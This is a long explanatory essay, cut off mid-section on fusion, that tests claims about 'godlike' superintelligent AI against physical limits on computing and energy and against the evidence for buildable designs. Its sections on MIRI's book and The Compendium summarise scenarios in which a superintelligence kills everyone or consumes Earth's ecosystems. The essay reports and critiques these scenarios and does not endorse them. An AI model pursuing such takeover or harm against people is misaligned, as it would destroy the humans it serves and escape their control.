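# Godlike AI: How to Judge Claims That Advanced AI Could Master Space, Matter and Simulation

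## What is claimed, and five questions that test it

"Godlike AI" is a loose name for a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose technology would approach the limits of physics. Writers say such a system could build spacecraft that travel between stars, surround the Sun with swarms of solar collectors, assemble goods atom by atom, and simulate whole worlds on computers. Nobody has built anything like this, but some forecasters expect a few of these technologies within years of the first machines that can out-think people. Their forecasts influence arguments about how fast companies should develop AI.

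The idea builds on an older one, superintelligence, which means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a usable threshold for it. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. This threshold is very high, but it covers only thinking and doesn't mention energy, materials or spacecraft. Saying that a superintelligence would surround the Sun with collectors adds a claim about what thinking can achieve in the physical world, which needs its own evidence.

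### Where the phrase comes from

Comparisons between machines and gods are older than today's AI companies. In a 1994 book on immortality, the physicist Frank Tipler imagined a machine at the end of time that would resurrect every creature that ever lived. Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* calls it a "God-like machine". In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, then the head of a research group that built "artificial brains", feared he was creating something that might become "rather godlike in future decades".

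Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, made "God-like AI" a public phrase in a Financial Times essay of April 2023. Companies usually describe their goal as AGI, artificial general intelligence, which is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Hogarth thought the abbreviation understated what they were trying to build. He used "God-like AI" for a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision, and can transform the world around it. He warned that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding". As a technical claim this is fairly modest, since the definition gives no scale for "transform the world" and includes nothing about stars. Hogarth was arguing for a slowdown, but he also reported the view of the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that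 talk of dangerous God-like AI is hype that helps companies attract attention and capital.

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues went further in *The Compendium*, a later and longer statement of the case that AI could cause human extinction. In their argument, AI takes over one human task after another until it can do everything a person can do at a computer. That includes AI research, so the system quickly gives way to superintelligence, and then to systems so powerful that AI is "best described as a god compared to humans". Here, "god" describes the gap between AI and people, which the five authors liken to the gap between people and the animals that people have driven extinct. A gap that wide could open up while the AI's technology was still far below the limits of physics.

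Readers raised objections when the authors posted their summary online. One pointed out that reality is chaotic in a way that chess isn't, so tiny measurement errors would ruin some predictions however powerful the predictor. Another challenged the animal comparison by pointing out that people have also set up nature reserves as they have become more capable. Several thought the extinction argument lacked detail, and the authors conceded that they were still working on it.

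### Technology at the edge of physics

The most concrete version of the claim is in Chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and Chapter 9 describes a fictional superintelligence that pushes its technology to the limits of what is possible. They list the technologies involved on the book's website, in their answer to the question *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*

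Some entries are close to existing work. Researchers are already trying to make artificial ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins. Engineers have built drones the size of small insects, and laboratories run early quantum computers. Other entries have no existing counterpart. In star lifting, machines would draw hydrogen out of a star and fuse it in a reactor, where they could capture almost all the energy. A Matrioshka brain would be a vast computer powered by a star. The list also includes self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's ecosystems and boil its oceans for cooling.

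Why expect technology to go that far? Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any particular invention is hard to call. That a superintelligence's technology would end up near the physical limits is, they say, "an easier call". The thought seems to be that one can predict where a long search will finish without predicting its route, provided that the searcher keeps finding improvements and keeps wanting them. Both conditions have to hold, and a chain of machines that work has to lead from here to there. Genewein and colleagues, who think it unlikely that AI will stall near human level, decline to take this step. One thing they are willing to call certain is that progress far beyond human level would not guarantee omnipotence, and their examples of feats that might stay out of reach include nanobots that reshape matter at will and Dyson spheres. (A Dyson sphere, in the version that engineers take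 seriously, is a Dyson swarm: a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around a star.)

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that it doesn't matter how near to the limits a superintelligence gets, which is fair as a description of their main argument. They wrote the chapter partly to convey the size of the stakes, and they think it very likely that the consequences would reach beyond one planet. MIRI calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene, and its research leaders put the chance above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. Killing everyone on Earth would take far less than star lifting, so the book's core argument about the danger neither depends on star-sized computers being possible nor shows that they are.

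### How large the claims are

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. The usual measure for engineering at this size is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use.

| Level | Power it commands | Watts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | Fuels, nuclear, hydro, wind and sunlight | 2 × 10¹³ |
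| Type I | A planet's | 10¹⁶ |
| Type II | A star's | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Type III | A galaxy's | 4 × 10³⁷ |

Kardashev put Type I at about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity used at the time. The higher figure in the table follows the astronomer Carl Sagan's later version.

A Type II civilization uses thirteen orders of magnitude more energy than humanity does. If our energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, we would reach that level in roughly 1,500 years. To reach it in ten years, we would have to double our energy use about every twelve weeks. Claiming that the machine could be built in ten years is therefore very different from claiming that it could be built in 1,500, even though the machine is the same.

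Intuition is a poor guide here. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, found it paradoxical that people picture star-sized engineering more easily than atomic-scale engineering, since molecular pumps and motors work in every reader's body. Those molecules are an existence proof, a working example that shows something is possible, but nobody has found one for a structure around a star.

### Could eventually, could soon, will

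Three statements about godlike AI are often made together: that a superintelligence *could eventually* send probes to other stars, that it *could soon* do so, within years of being built, and that it *will* do so. Supporting "could eventually" requires known physics and a plausible machine. Supporting "could soon" also requires a schedule that allows time for experiments, mines and factories. Supporting "will" requires all of that, plus reasons to think that somebody will build the AI, that the AI or its owners will want the probes, and that no war, law or shortage will prevent the launch.

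Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) has examples from both ends. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-replicating probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They argued that within decades humanity would be able to launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, forecasts that a vast population of superhuman AIs will invent ever better successors. She thinks that "a year or two" into that process they will likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

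A study like Armstrong and Sandberg's can't make a forecast like Cotra's "a year or two" much more likely, because its calculations would be just as sound if nobody ever built a superintelligence, or if one took two thousand years to launch its first probe.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this slip in a single sentence, when they say they wrote the ending as they did because it is their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". A best guess about what happens is a "will" claim, but physical possibility supports only a "could eventually" claim. Their material on star lifting shows that a star holds a great deal of hydrogen and that somebody has proposed a way to extract it. Whether a superintelligence would extract it depends on their separate arguments about what such a system would want and be able to do.

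"Will" claims also come with odds, which readers tend to overlook. The scenario *AI 2027* states "predictive accuracy" as its goal, and its title looks like a predicted date. *AI 2027* later added a note that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later, which means they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

### The five questions

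Any of these claims can be put through the same five questions.

1. **Does physics allow it?** Some things are out of reach for any mind with any budget. The checklist *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* has faster-than-light travel as item 49, directly after the use of every planet in the solar system. Relativity, as physicists understand it, rules out the one and has no objection to the other.
2. **Is there a workable design?** Somebody has to have described a machine in enough detail for others to check the calculations.
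3. **Will AI be capable enough?** This is about how skilled AI systems will become, and when.
4. **Is intelligence what is missing?** If slow experiments or scarce materials cause the delay, extra thinking may not shorten it much.
5. **How fast could it be built?** A finished blueprint still needs energy, mines and factories, and these take time to grow.

A claim can pass one question and fail the next because each tests something different. In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and found, as Epoch AI recounts, that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could reach the speeds needed for space travel but gunpowder could not. Physics allowed spaceflight, but a gunpowder design would have failed. The first rocket took another 41 years to reach space because people still had to build engines and test stands and raise money. Epoch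 AI admits that it picked this example because it turned out well, and that failed predictions of the same kind are harder to see. Even if a claim has a four in five chance of passing each question, given that it passed the earlier ones, it has only about a one in three chance of passing all five.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about the later questions. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Cotra, recorded in October 2025, experts differ by a factor of 1,000 over AI's impact. Cotra has noticed that people's views of the risk correlate with how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction. It finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research, but it is much less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding back interstellar probes. A nuclear weapon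 is harder to make than an axe, no matter who makes it, and few people have tried to work out how hard the futuristic technologies are.

Epoch AI's remedy is to choose one technology, define it exactly, state some assumptions about the AI (how many copies, how fast they run, what machinery they can operate), and estimate the time or resources needed. It suggests modelling a weaker AI than the one claimed, to meet the objection that nobody can model a mind far above their own, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs, each only as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too, and nobody has to guess how they would do it. If the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but the two sides would at least have a specific obstacle to argue about.

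## Does physics allow it? The limits on computing and energy

Physical limits are the easiest part of this subject to quantify because they hold for every machine, whoever or whatever designed it. They restrict an AI's thinking as well as what it can build, since an AI runs on hardware that takes up space, holds energy and gives off heat. Physicists have worked out how each of these limits what a computer can do.

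### Heat, speed, memory and distance

A computer must give off heat when it erases information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that the minimum is *kT* ln 2 joules for each bit (a single 0 or 1), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of what physics allows very large computers to do, puts this minimum at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so when a memory cell that held either a 0 or a 1 is reset to 0, the difference between those states must pass into the random motion of molecules, as heat. The minimum is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is about a hundredth as large.

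John von Neumann, who helped design the first computers, guessed in the 1950s that every logical step must give off this much heat. Seth Lloyd explains why von Neumann was wrong in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, 2000). An AND gate loses information because it turns two bits into one, but a NOT gate only swaps 0 and 1, so it loses none and in principle gives off no heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to do any computation using only steps that can run backwards, an approach known as reversible computing. Engineers have built circuits on this principle that waste less energy than ordinary ones, and by Sandberg's account the approach needs only modest extra resources, mainly memory. Some heat is still unavoidable. Correcting an error is irreversible, since many wrong states lead to the same right one, and a computer that takes in information from an unpredictable world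 can't always undo the changes that information causes.

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds to move from one distinguishable state to another, where *ħ*, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore do at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) simple operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for every joule it contains. The machine holds this energy and need not turn it into heat. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

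Some earlier versions of the speed limit rested on a misreading of the uncertainty principle, and Landauer was scathing about such arguments: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Margolus and Levitin proved their version. The tiny quantum computers that existed when Lloyd wrote already flipped bits as fast as the formula allows for the energy involved.

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. If we count mass as energy, a one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre could hold up to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, and a single proton could hold 44. The bound is very loose. Lloyd treated a kilogram's worth of energy in a litre as radiation and estimated from the number of states it could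 occupy that it could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, eleven orders of magnitude below the bound.

Finally, no signal can travel faster than light, so delays matter more as a mind gets bigger or faster. A human brain acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second, and light covers 30,000 kilometres in one tenth. Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at human speed could stretch that far, more than twice the width of the Earth, before delays slowed it down. The same mind running a million times faster would have to fit inside 30 metres. Larger machines could still work, but only if their parts did most of their processing locally, as happens in human reflexes.

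These limits conflict in a very large computer. Packing it tightly shortens the delays but traps heat, because a sphere's volume grows faster than its surface. A solid ball that gives off just one watt per cubic metre would have a surface hotter than 1,000 kelvin if its radius exceeded 170 kilometres. Spreading the machine out solves the heat problem but lengthens the delays. Sandberg calculated how far from the Sun a shell of computers around it should be to erase the most bits per second. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the best distance is about 150 times Neptune's, and a signal would need more than seven weeks to cross from one side of the shell to the other. He dismisses the design as far too large to be practical.

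### One kilogram of matter

Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". By *E* = *mc*², it contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy. For that amount of energy, Margolus and Levitin's formula gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Nobody could build this machine. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. To use all of it, the laptop would have to turn its own matter into radiation. Its memory would then be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and its builders would have to keep that plasma inside a litre and control every part of it. Even if the laptop made only about one error in ten billion operations, removing those errors would require it to take in and give off 4 ×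 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun.

He also gives a more modest figure, for a kilogram of ordinary matter that doesn't explode. Suppose that every atomic nucleus in it stored one bit, and that the bits flipped as fast as the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow, about 10¹⁵ times a second. The total would be roughly 10⁴⁰ operations per second. By Landauer's formula, if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times all the power that humanity uses. The figure of 10⁴⁰ therefore applies only to a machine that computes almost perfectly reversibly. Getting the answers out would be slow too. The kilogram would hold about 10²⁵ bits, and reading them all at 10¹² bits per second would take hundreds of thousands of years.

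### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, tries to estimate how far computing for AI could grow in practice from today's level. It measures this growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Software that does the same job with a tenth of the operations increases effective compute tenfold.

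| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
| Better chips | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 | Sunlight reaching the Earth, and AI's share of electricity |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | about 9 more | The Sun's output |

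Multiplying the factors means adding their orders of magnitude, which gives a total of about 23 with energy from Earth and 32 with all of the Sun's energy. (An earlier version put software at 13, which made the totals 24 and 33.) Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The estimate also leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and Forethought warns that progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits.

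The chip figure is easy to recalculate. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A typical operation on an AI chip takes in two numbers and puts out one, so if the numbers are 8 bits long, it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to cover intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It assumes that today's chips manage about 10¹³, so their energy efficiency could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

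The least certain number in this calculation is the 10. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, and most of them lose information. A chip built that way would reach its limit more than an order of magnitude sooner. Making the steps inside the multiplier reversible would recover that loss, and a fully reversible computer could go beyond 6.5 orders of magnitude. According to an Epoch AI estimate that the note uses, chips of the present kind have room for only about a 200-fold gain, so most of the six orders depend on a technology that nobody has developed yet. The brain is weak evidence that such large gains are possible. If it does 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure behind the software estimate, and runs on about 20 watts, it is only five times as energy-efficient as the chips.

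The energy figures have firmer support. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000, and capturing all the Sun's light would multiply it by another billion. Forethought's note puts the total increase at 14 orders of magnitude. Using the Sun's measured output gives 15, because going from humanity's 2 × 10¹³ watts to the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ is 13 orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold larger share for AI adds two.

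The energy exists, but that doesn't make it easy to collect. If the 3,000-fold increase starts from humanity's whole energy use, it would mean capturing about a third of all the sunlight that strikes Earth, including the oceans. The further billionfold increase would need collectors all around the Sun, and whether anyone could build them is a separate engineering question.

### The software estimate and GPT-6

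Software is the largest item in the table and has the weakest support, and it is not really a physical limit. Forethought's estimate starts with human learning. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does 10²⁴ operations in 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Forethought assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations. If an operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, people would be learning with five orders of magnitude less computing, so software should have at least that much room to improve.

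Another four to ten orders of magnitude come from ways a machine might learn better than a brain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a range for each. A brain sees very little data for its size, and fixing that might bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material might bring a gain of 3 to 300 times, and freedom from the physical constraints on brains 3 to 100 times. The paper also counts the time people spend on things other than study, variation between people, improvements to the brain's learning method, and the slowness of talking. Multiplied together, the factors come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10, partly because 14 seemed extremely high and partly because they may have counted some gains twice. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork and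 call it "a massive remaining uncertainty". The biggest comparable historical gain they could find was two orders of magnitude in three years.

Davidson and Houlden say that by ten orders of magnitude they mean a fixed amount of computing would produce a much more capable system, and that the possible savings at a fixed level of ability could be much smaller. A machine can't learn what a person learns with a ten-billionth of the computing, because a ten-billionth of 10²⁴ operations is 10¹⁴, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second. But defining the gains by increased ability makes the figure very hard to test, because nobody has a system that far above human ability to compare it with.

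The assumption about GPT-6 is easier to check, since OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company does not appear to have published how much computing went into it, but a rough estimate is possible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell hardware. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source. A chip of this kind can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed, which is a guess, the total would be about 10²⁷ operations.

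A second calculation gives a similar result. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many times the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training in a month. That training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, so the data centre could perform somewhat under 2 × 10²⁷ operations in four months.

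The figure of 10²⁹ was probably about a hundred times too high. Forethought had extended a pattern in which each new GPT model took roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke the pattern, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that it used less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A run of 10²⁹ may still happen, since Epoch AI calculated that the data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹.

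Replacing 10²⁹ with 10²⁷ lowers the software figure from 12 to 10 orders of magnitude, and the totals become 21 and 30. That change is well within the paper's margin of uncertainty. The other half of the comparison is more worrying, because nobody knows whether an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as an operation in a brain, and the calculation needs some answer to that.

### From operations to achievements

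Even if software never improves again, the chip and energy figures leave room for computing to grow by 11 orders of magnitude on Earth and 20 with the Sun's whole output. Chips running at Landauer's limit, at room temperature and with all of the Sun's power, would do about 10⁴⁶ operations per second, the equivalent of 10³¹ human brains on the figure used above. If those numbers were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the physical limits would still be far above today's level of computing.

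It is much harder to say what all this computing would achieve. Genewein and colleagues list the same physical limits, along with others from logic and mathematics, and point out that these don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. One reason is that the computing needed grows at very different rates for different problems. In some planning problems, every extra item doubles the work of checking all the possibilities. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, so if today's computers can handle 50 items by brute force, computers powered by the whole Sun could handle 116. A cleverer method, if one exists, might handle thousands of items on a laptop. Genewein and colleagues note that chess programs got good by searching more efficiently, and that simply adding computing power to a brute-force search fails.

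## Is there a workable design? From possible to buildable

Physics allows machines far beyond anything that exists, but somebody still has to design and build them. Writers who expect godlike AI usually assume that a good enough engineer can build whatever physics allows. Their argument depends mostly on this assumption, because nobody has a finished design for a star-sized computer.

### Two versions of the premise

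The bolder version comes from *The Beginning of Infinity*, a 2011 book by the Oxford physicist David Deutsch. He argues that any physical change someone might want to make "in a given time with given resources" is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". Eliason quotes the main passage in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. Deutsch is arguing against biologists such as John Haldane and Richard Dawkins, who doubted that evolved brains could understand most of the universe.

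*All Problems Are Solvable*, a set of notes, records David Deutsch's reasoning from a conversation with the writer Sam Harris. If nobody could ever make some change, however much they knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and the laws of nature would explain it. So those laws must forbid the change.

This can sound like a tautology, since people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* accepts the point and replies that Deutsch's real claim is that there are no barriers to gaining the knowledge. That claim matters, but the argument about regularities doesn't establish it. Even if someone with the right knowledge could make a change, it's possible that no person or machine will ever find that knowledge. The qualification about time and resources also matters, because the laws of nature might permit a change over a thousand years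 but not in ten.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" here means consistent with material constraints as well as physical laws. A civilisation that collapses or gives up research is not a counterexample, because it doesn't meet the condition. A failed design isn't one either, because the conjecture is about capabilities, such as reaching another star, and another device might provide the same capability. Bostrom sets no date, and he adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. The conjecture can therefore support a claim that something could eventually be done, but not that it could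 be done soon or that it will be done.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour decides which parts fill first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. The comparison works only if sand can reach every corner, which is the point in dispute. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might never develop it even though they could.

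### What a design study can show

Applying the conjecture requires knowing which technologies are possible. Bostrom thinks the best available method is probably what the engineer Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering". Drexler is best known for proposing atomically precise manufacturing, in which every atom of a product is put in a chosen place. His method produces design studies, which are calculations showing that a machine nobody can yet build would work under known physics.

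In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler illustrates the method with rockets, which Tsiolkovsky's equation had shown to be possible. Nobody yet had the metalworking skill to build a large one, but engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure reasonably accurately. Those who did the calculations were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

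A design study may use only physics that experiments have thoroughly tested. For example, Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, rules out wormhole designs because they depend on theory that is too new, and a prediction that long-range weather forecasts will become accurate because it depends on a scientific discovery that nobody has made.

Drexler's method also calls for wide safety margins. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998, a microscopic tank of compressed oxygen with walls of diamond or corundum. Freitas calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but set its pressure at only 1,000, so it would hold even if he had overestimated its strength nearly a hundredfold. At that lower pressure, it would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as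 natural cells of the same volume.

A margin protects only against errors in the quantity it applies to, though. Freitas assumed the body would tolerate his cells because it tolerates diamond-like coatings on some medical devices. If the immune system reacted differently to huge numbers of loose particles, a stronger tank wouldn't help. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that his exact design might well not work.

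Drexler answers this kind of worry in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, which has an appendix on the method. A scientist is usually looking for the one right answer, so several rival answers mean uncertainty, but an engineer needs only one design that works, so several candidates are a reason for confidence. For the same reason, Drexler picked designs that were easy to analyse over designs that would perform best. If a clumsy machine would work, a better one presumably could too. He worked out a computer made of sliding diamond rods, for example, because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronics on that scale.

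These studies lack a test. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) judged that the mathematics in *Nanosystems* holds up well enough to be interesting, but found only a handful of relevant published experiments. Mistakes can also spread from one study to the next. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Freitas once miscalculated the upper limit on how fast self-copying machines could multiply because he relied on a false assumption in *Nanosystems* that overstated how much radiation shielding they need.

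A strong design study relies on measurements of how every important material and process behaves, has margins larger than any likely error, and includes more than one way to make each critical part. A single unmeasured property can invalidate the study if everything else in the design depends on it.

Even a strong study doesn't show when a design could be built. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* quotes Drexler saying that the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown". But according to a reader's comment on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, he came last in a comparison of seven futurists' forecasts from 1995, having expected complete molecular assemblers and uploaded minds by 2026. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, agrees with him about the physics but thinks it is little guide to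 how fast the technology will develop. Hanson guessed that 27 years of progress had achieved 10 to 30 per cent of what was needed, which would leave one to three centuries to go at that pace.

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that something is buildable comes in several strengths. The table starts with the strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
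| A working example in nature | The thing is possible, at full scale | Whether people can make it, or make it from other materials | Algae, which use sunlight to copy themselves |
| A working prototype | People can make at least a small one | Cost, size and reliability | A one-kilobyte memory that stores data by the positions of atoms |
| A detailed design | Known physics gives no reason for it to fail | Unforeseen problems, and how to build it | Freitas's blood cell |
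| No known law against it | Very little | Almost everything | A wormhole |

Nature's machines come first because they have run for billions of years, but a prototype is better evidence of whether *people* can build something.

People can easily read too much into a natural example. Richard Jones, a physicist and a critic of Drexler, agrees in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that living cells prove machines can work at the scale of single molecules. But those machines consist largely of protein and work in water, so they are much weaker evidence for dry machines made of diamond. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* treats small animals, which can double their numbers in one to three days, as firmer ground for predicting fast-growing industry than atomically precise manufacturing. Epoch AI is wary even of the step from animals to industry. Nobody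 knows whether the comparison holds for factories run by AI, although fruit flies show that physical things can double within days.

### Feynman's hundred atoms

One famous estimate of this kind is old enough to check. In a talk on 29 December 1959, printed in Caltech's magazine (Feynman 1960), the physicist Richard Feynman asked how compactly people could store information. He allowed 100 atoms for each bit and put the contents of all the world's books at about 10¹⁵ bits. At that density, the books would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch (0.13 millimetres) wide, the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. He knew that 100 atoms per bit was a conservative figure, because DNA uses only about 50.

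Commercial storage is still about five orders of magnitude less dense than Feynman's cube. Flash memory chips of the mid-2020s hold roughly 20 billion bits per square millimetre, in a stack of layers about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, which is some 25 million atoms per bit. If Anyone Builds It compares the cube with a modern two-terabyte memory card and puts the gap at no more than three orders of magnitude. But on the page's own figures, the card holds a fifty-seventh of Feynman's library in a storage element 0.6 millimetres wide, which makes it about 6,000 times less dense than the cube. The 0.6 millimetres also looks too small, which would make the gap seem narrower than it is.

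Laboratories have come much closer. Besides the atomic memory in the table, researchers have stored books and films in synthetic DNA, though reading and writing it is slow and expensive. Feynman was right that storage this dense is possible, as every living cell showed. But after nearly 67 years of work, one of the fastest-improving industries in history still doesn't sell a product that stores a bit in a hundred atoms. As a forecast for the few decades that followed, his estimate would have been badly wrong.

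### Objections and replies

A thing can be stable and still be unreachable, because no sequence of steps leads to it. It is easy to describe a flawless one-kilogram ball of diamond without knowing how to make it. Evolution often gets stuck this way, since each small change has to be useful by itself. If an improvement needs five genes together and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five. This is why the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat still runs down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all.

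Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can plan ahead and jump over such gaps. That's true, but engineers face a similar problem, because they have to make every new tool with the tools they already have. Drexler admitted, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that his assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". He does sketch a route to his own machines in *Nanosystems*, working backwards from the finished factory through simpler and simpler devices. Defenders add that one workable route is enough, so a sceptic would have to rule out every route. This is a good reply to anyone who says such machines can never be built, but it gives no reason to expect them soon.

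Finding the design might also take too much computing. A protein 100 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, since each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. Suppose the Sun-powered chips described earlier, at 10⁴⁶ operations per second, could test one sequence with each operation. If they had been running since the Big Bang, they would have tested less than one sequence in 10⁶⁶.

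Evolution and biochemists don't search like that, because a small change to a working protein often produces another working protein. But Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this depends on the weak forces that fold proteins. In a material with strong bonds throughout, a random change is less likely to produce something useful, so a designer has to stick to structures simple enough to calculate. Drexler thinks AI is already helping, and titled a recent essay *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*. How much it helps will depend on the design problem.

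A technology can be physically possible and still cost too much to be worth using. Alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold, and physicists can now do it in particle accelerators, but the gold costs far more to make than it's worth. A technology may also have no market until it is almost finished. Szabo calls this the "product desert", a phrase he connects with the writer Tim May, and suggests writing business plans for imaginary industries to see whether any route to the finished technology could pay for itself. Bostrom argues that general progress in instruments and understanding can make a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough to develop it. This seems convincing for small devices that share tools with profitable industries, but less so for a structure that would use up a planet's worth of material, since better instruments don't reduce the amount of material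 very much.

### Fusion power

Deutsch's example of something physics permits is a fusion reactor, which would generate power by joining light atomic nuclei. Sivers, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes him saying that since no law forbids one, "it can only be a matter of knowing how". We know fusion works because it powers the Sun, and engineers had set it off in a hydrogen bomb by 1952. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades.

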